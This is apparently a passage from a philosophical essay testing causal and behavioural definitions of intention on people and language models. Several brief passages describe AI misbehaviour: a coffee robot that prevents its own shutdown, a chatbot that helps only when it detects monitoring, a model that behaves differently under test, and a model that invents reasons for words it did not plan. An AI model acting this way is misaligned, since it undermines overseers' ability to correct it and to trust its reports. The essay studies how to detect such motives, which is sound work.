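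In Ward and colleagues' first, informal definition, an agent that does a intends to cause outcome o if some other action, a′, would be just as good for it if a′ were guaranteed to cause o too. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would not start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intends to get the money. He would still start it if something else were going to destroy the car, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

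To apply the same test to Mara, suppose she assigns a value of 10 to her brother having company, −2 to taking the train, and −3 to missing rehearsal. Going then has a total value of 10 − 2 − 3 = 5, and staying at home has a value of 0.

| What we guarantee | Going yields | Staying yields |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 0 |
| Her brother has company | 5 | 10 |
| She misses rehearsal | 5 | −3 |
| Both | 5 | 7 |

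If her brother will have company anyway, Mara does better by staying at home, so she intends to give him company. If she will miss rehearsal anyway, she still does better by going, so she does not intend to miss it. The last row shows why the definition needs a further restriction. Guaranteeing both results also makes staying the better choice, but only because it guarantees the company, so the missed rehearsal should not count as intended.

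For Nora, the 10 comes from the inheritance. Suppose her brother will leave her his money because she turned up. Guaranteeing that he has company then changes nothing, since she still gets 5 by going and 0 by staying, so she does not intend him to have company. Suppose instead that he will leave her the money because he had company. Guaranteeing the company then guarantees the inheritance too, and staying gets her 10, so she intends the company as a means. Ward and colleagues want this result, and they give the similar example of a robot that fetches coffee and intends each necessary step, including getting the beans and preventing anyone from switching it off.

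Nora was trying to earn her brother's gratitude by keeping him company, so the second model seems closer to her plan. But he might be grateful for her company and not for a neighbour's. If so, she intends that he has *her* company, and guaranteeing him a neighbour's would make no difference. The verdict therefore depends on how finely the modeller describes the outcomes, which the definition does not specify.

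The numbers also do not show why anyone values the outcome. Mara's 10 comes from worry and Owen's from a sense of duty, but if both attach it to the same result, the test does not distinguish between them. We could tell them apart if Owen thought it was his duty to go in person, because he would not be satisfied by a guarantee that somebody else would keep his brother company. But that would be a difference in what he wants to achieve, not in why he wants it.

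### What the short definition leaves out

An agent may have several reasons for what it does. Suppose Mara would also see an old friend on her trip, which is worth 6 to her, so that going yields 11 in total. If we guarantee company for her brother, staying yields only 10, and if we guarantee that she sees her friend, staying yields only 6. She would still go in either case, so the short definition implies that she intends neither result, although they are her only reasons for going. If we guarantee both, staying yields 16 and she would stay. Ward and colleagues' fuller definition therefore allows a set of outcomes to pass the test together, provided that no smaller set would pass.

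If seeing the friend is worth only 4, going yields 9. Guaranteeing company is then enough to make staying better, and seeing the friend becomes a welcome side effect. This seems right if Mara will run into her friend at the station. But if she makes a detour to see her friend, we should compare the trip with the same trip without the detour, and on that comparison she does intend to see her friend. So the result also depends on which alternatives the modeller considers.

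Chance creates another complication, because an agent may cause a result on some occasions and not on others. The final definition applies to a policy, which states what the agent will do in response to whatever it observes. An agent that follows policy π intentionally causes the outcomes O in circumstances e if:

1. There is a set of outcomes Y that includes O, and each outcome in Y has a set of circumstances. For the outcomes in O, these circumstances include e.
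2. Some alternative policy π′ would be at least as good as π if, in those circumstances, we fixed the outcomes in Y as they would be under π.
3. No smaller set of outcomes or circumstances meets condition 2.

In symbols, condition 2 is

EU(π) ≤ EU(π′ with Y fixed as under π)

where EU is expected utility, the average value of the result weighted by the probabilities. When Mara goes for her brother's company alone, this is 5 ≤ 10. The probabilities and causal links in the model are those the agent believes in, so a person can intend a result that was never really possible.

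If a neighbour visits Mara's brother every tenth Saturday, he has company on those days whether or not Mara comes. On this definition, she does not intentionally cause him to have company then. That may sound wrong, because she set out to give him company, but the definition concerns what an agent brings about on purpose in particular circumstances. Ward and colleagues say explicitly that they are not defining intentions for the future.

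The role of circumstances also explains their main disagreement with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, an agent intends to bring about an outcome if it intends to influence the relevant variable, the outcome is possible under its policy, and no other possible outcome is better for it. Ward and colleagues consider a video recommendation algorithm that benefits when the user keeps watching. The best possible result for the algorithm is that the user falls asleep with the app running, which it cannot influence. On the earlier definition, the algorithm intends this result but not the ordinary viewing that its recommendations produce. Ward and colleagues prove that their definition avoids this mistake, because an agent can intentionally cause only what its decision actually causes, at least according to the agent's own model of the world.

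They also prove that an intended outcome must lie on a path of arrows from the decision to some utility. Bob therefore did not intend to destroy Alice's car, since no arrow leads from the car to anything he values. Deciding whether Mara intended to miss rehearsal requires the numbers as well as the diagram, because missing it lowers her utility by 3 and so lies on such a path.

### Agreement with courts and ordinary speakers

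The causal definition distinguishes Anscombe's hired man from the conspirator. If the household were certain to die anyway, the hired man would still have to pump to earn his wages, but the conspirator would have no reason to pump. So only the conspirator intends the deaths. Lawyers call this kind of intention direct intent. Ward and colleagues deliberately leave out the wider kind of intent that a jury may find under *Woollin*.

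Ward and colleagues' definition counts more results outside the agent's control as intentional than Malle and Knobe's does. Under it, a woman who buys a winning lottery ticket intentionally causes herself to win, because she would not have needed the ticket if she were going to receive the jackpot anyway. Malle and Knobe would say that winning was only her goal. The legal scholar Hal Ashton, whose requirements for a definition Ward and colleagues discuss, argues that a result can be intended even if it is unlikely, because otherwise people could attempt crimes that were unlikely to succeed and deny intending them.

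The definition works less well for causes that bypass a person's choice. Ward and colleagues describe Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He becomes so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. They say that Louis did not intend this death because he did not know who the pedestrian was. That is true, but he would not have killed his uncle intentionally even if he had recognised him just before losing control. The definition takes a decision as given and identifies what it was for, so it cannot explain why losing control of a car, or shaking from nerves, is not a decision.

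The causal definition also mostly leaves out commitment, which Cohen and Levesque's definition addresses. Ward and colleagues say that an agent commits itself by choosing a policy, since the policy covers what it will do later. But their model contains only one decision, so the agent never has a chance to reconsider, unlike Mara, who could reconsider on Thursday and Friday.

### Inferring intentions from behaviour

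Researchers usually cannot look up a computer program's beliefs and utilities, so Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural version of their definition. We fix an outcome and see whether the system changes what it does. If it does, and no smaller intervention would have had that effect, the system behaviourally intended the outcome. Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree if the system always does what is best for it, however we intervene, and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so.

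Most real systems meet those conditions only roughly. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the behavioural version may apply to a very broad range of systems. Under that version, a thermostat that turns off the heating when we warm the room by other means would intend the room to be warm. They consider such descriptions more appropriate the more closely the system resembles a rational agent.

Earlier researchers had run a suitable test on programs that played CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin at the far end of each level. One program had trained only on levels with the coin in its usual place. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the program still went to the end of the level. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another program, which had trained with coins in many places, took the coin and stopped heading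 for the end, so by the behavioural test it intended to get the coin.

Ward and colleagues also tried their test on GPT-4, a language model released by OpenAI in 2023. They asked it whether someone who might be having a heart attack should chew aspirin, and it replied that the person should get emergency help. When they added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended aspirin. They took this change as evidence that GPT-4 intended its first reply to make the user seek help. In another trial, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It gave hints until the user said the word, and kept hinting if the user said "apple" instead.

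One of these trials, though now dated, illustrates a problem that better models do not remove. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the researchers added that the user already knew how to make it. By the behavioural test, it had therefore intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest two explanations for the refusal. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with an explosive until the prompt named it in English, in which case it did not intend to teach anyone about explosives. Or it may have made the connection all along, and the new wording led it to give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. In that case, it may have intended to teach the user. The added sentence was supposed to guarantee that the user knew how to make the explosive, but it may also have changed what the model represented or what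 it was aiming at.

More generally, the same behaviour can fit several motives. Suppose two chatbots both answer ordinary questions helpfully, but one prioritises the user's benefit and the other helps only when it detects signs of monitoring. They could give the same answers to almost every question and differ only in the few conversations without such signs. Reading more ordinary conversations would not help us tell them apart, any more than watching Mara and Nora on the platform would. Researchers need situations where the two motives would lead to different behaviour, or evidence from inside the system.

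Even a well-chosen situation may mislead researchers, because a chatbot that detects it is in a test may behave differently for that reason alone. Checking every combination of outcomes is also impractical, as Ward and colleagues concede, so researchers can seldom show that the outcome they fixed belongs to the smallest set that makes a difference.

*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes a graded measure, the intention quotient, for agents whose decisions involve probabilities. An investigator could use it after an accident to help decide who or what was responsible. A graded measure suits cases where the evidence only partly supports an explanation, although someone still has to decide how high the quotient must be before it affects the verdict.

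### Representations and stable tendencies

Whether a language model has intentions in a fuller sense depends partly on what is going on inside it. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether such models have internal states that represent the world, and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They are fairly confident that the models have such internal states. One of their main examples, from 2023, is a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers read the model's internal activity with a much simpler program, called a probe, and could identify whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate of only 1.7 percent.

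Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure whether language models have dispositions to act. In favour, they point out that programs built on language models now write software over many steps, divide a task into smaller ones, run tests, and try something else when a plan fails. Such a program may print its plan as a list and then follow it. But a small change in the wording of a request can change the model's behaviour greatly, which makes it hard to identify any goal that the model pursues consistently.

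Goldstein and Levinstein consider two replies. The first is that each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own goals, so an agent playing chess has no interest in the poem another one wrote yesterday. The second is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the variation. This reply needs independent support, because almost any helpful answer could be an attempt to please. They recommend testing whether a model's strategy in a game stays the same when researchers vary the prompt, which would provide some of that support.

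They also mention that users set these programs' goals and that each session starts with no memory of earlier ones. The first point seems a weak objection to saying that the programs have intentions. An employee can intend to finish a report her manager asked for, and on Castelfranchi's account people can adopt goals from other people's demands. The lack of memory matters more, but mainly for long-term plans. A program with no record of Wednesday's session could not keep Wednesday's plan until Saturday, but it might have an intention for the length of one task.

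### Planned words

In *Intention-like representations in language models?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams looked for states inside a model that do the work of intentions. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, explain that he used five marks of intention, drawn largely from Bratman:

- Direction: it has the function of making the world match its content.
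- Distance in time: it can concern something that will happen later.
- Abstraction: more than one specific action could satisfy it.
- Commitment: it fits with other intentions, ends deliberation and resists reconsideration.
- Planning: it plays a central part in a system of plans.

Williams considered two kinds of internal state. A function vector is a pattern of activity that represents a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and causes the model to carry it out. An output feature is a pattern that makes a particular word more or less likely to appear. Researchers have found that output features for the last word of a rhyming couplet were already present when the model was near the beginning of the line, and that these features affected the words leading up to the rhyme.

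According to Friedman and Duede, Williams thinks that both kinds of state can be abstract and plausibly have the function of directing what the model writes. They can also concern words at least ten positions ahead, though this is a short distance compared with planning on Wednesday to visit someone on Saturday. The evidence for commitment and planning is mixed. When a model seems to have settled on "hat" as its rhyme, it may still write a line that would also suit "cat", as though the rejected word were still influencing it. Williams concludes that if these states are intentions, they are so in a different sense from ours.

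Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep alternatives open. Someone may choose how to carry out one plan partly so that she can switch to another, as Mara did when she reserved a seat on the train and asked a colleague for a lift. So the influence of "cat" does not rule out commitment to "hat". But there is also evidence that Mara is committed, because she turns down other invitations for Saturday and looks for another way to travel if both arrangements fail. To find similar evidence in a model, researchers would have to block the planned rhyme and see what the model did over a longer stretch of text. Friedman and Duede recommend combining studies of a model's internal states with observations of its behaviour in varied settings.

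Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has studied whether a model can report what it had planned to write. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey described experiments in which researchers inserted an out-of-place word into a model's reply, as if the model had written it, and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model tended to call the word an accident. When the researchers also added a pattern associated with the word to the record of the model's earlier internal activity, the model was more likely to say it had intended the word, and it sometimes invented a reason for it.

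If the model had judged only by whether the word suited the conversation, changing its earlier activity should have made no difference. So its answers seem to depend partly on a trace of what it had been about to write. People in experiments have also defended a photograph they did not choose, but the experimenters could not change their earlier state while keeping everything else the same. The result still doesn't show that the model had an intention, because a trace can make a word likely without any commitment to it. The model's invented explanation also shows that its report can be wrong about why the word appeared.

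### Sampling and choice

Some philosophers doubt that such findings could ever be enough. A language model usually calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that this random step is not a choice, because nothing weighs the alternatives or endorses the result. He adds that a model has no point of view from which it could take its words as its own.

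Keshet is right that randomness does not amount to choice, but it does not rule out choice either. If Schurger and colleagues are right, a random fluctuation in the brain determines exactly when a student in Libet's experiment bends his finger, yet we can still say that he bends it on purpose. As Keshet notes, software can also remove the random step by always taking the most probable continuation. Sampling therefore need not affect whether a model chooses, which depends on Keshet's other claims.

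Keshet's argument therefore depends mainly on his claim that a model's states are not *about* anything for the model itself. He compares them with the reading on a thermometer, which is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. Goldstein and Levinstein would dispute this comparison, since the Othello model's internal board affects its moves whether or not anybody interprets it. Keshet could answer that a cause inside a machine is still not meaningful to the machine, but then it is unclear what evidence about the machine's workings could count against him.

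His conclusion is also about moral responsibility, which requires more than intention. A two-year-old can intend to pull a cat's tail without being responsible for it as an adult would be. So even if language models are not responsible for what they write, they might have a simpler kind of intention.

A related dispute concerns whether the outputs of language models have meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider cases in which a model makes up a new name and uses it for something new. They suggest that we could explain how such a name refers to anything if the model had beliefs, desires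 and intentions. Since both arguments connect meaning to intention, someone who is sure that the new name refers to something has a reason to credit the model with intentions, and someone who is sure that the model has none has a reason to deny that the name refers.

### What satisfying a definition proves

A formal definition can settle what follows from a set of assumptions. Ward and colleagues used the recommendation algorithm as a counterexample to show, without a survey, that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition lets an agent intend something it cannot influence. Mara's numbers likewise prove that an agent can foresee a result, cause it and care about it without intending it in the causal sense. Anyone who disagrees must reject the definition or the model, and can say exactly which part is wrong.

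A proof cannot show that the definition captures what people mean by "intention". We have to test it on cases that we understand independently, and the two families of definition would often give different results. One program might keep a goal until it succeeded without calculating what it would do if the outcome were guaranteed. Another might choose an act for the sake of its outcome and finish within a second, with no time to persist. Mara's intention meets both standards on an ordinary weekend, which may be why the same word seems to fit both.

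Neither definition mentions experience. In the logic of persistent goals, "belief" means whatever plays a certain role in the agent's reasoning, and the causal definition requires only a decision, a model of its effects, and a ranking of the results. A system could therefore satisfy either definition whether or not it felt anything, just as the thermostat passes the behavioural test without giving us reason to think it feels the cold. Lederman and Mahowald make a similar point about interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if they explain its behaviour well. This view allows very simple creatures to have intentions and leaves open whether they are conscious.
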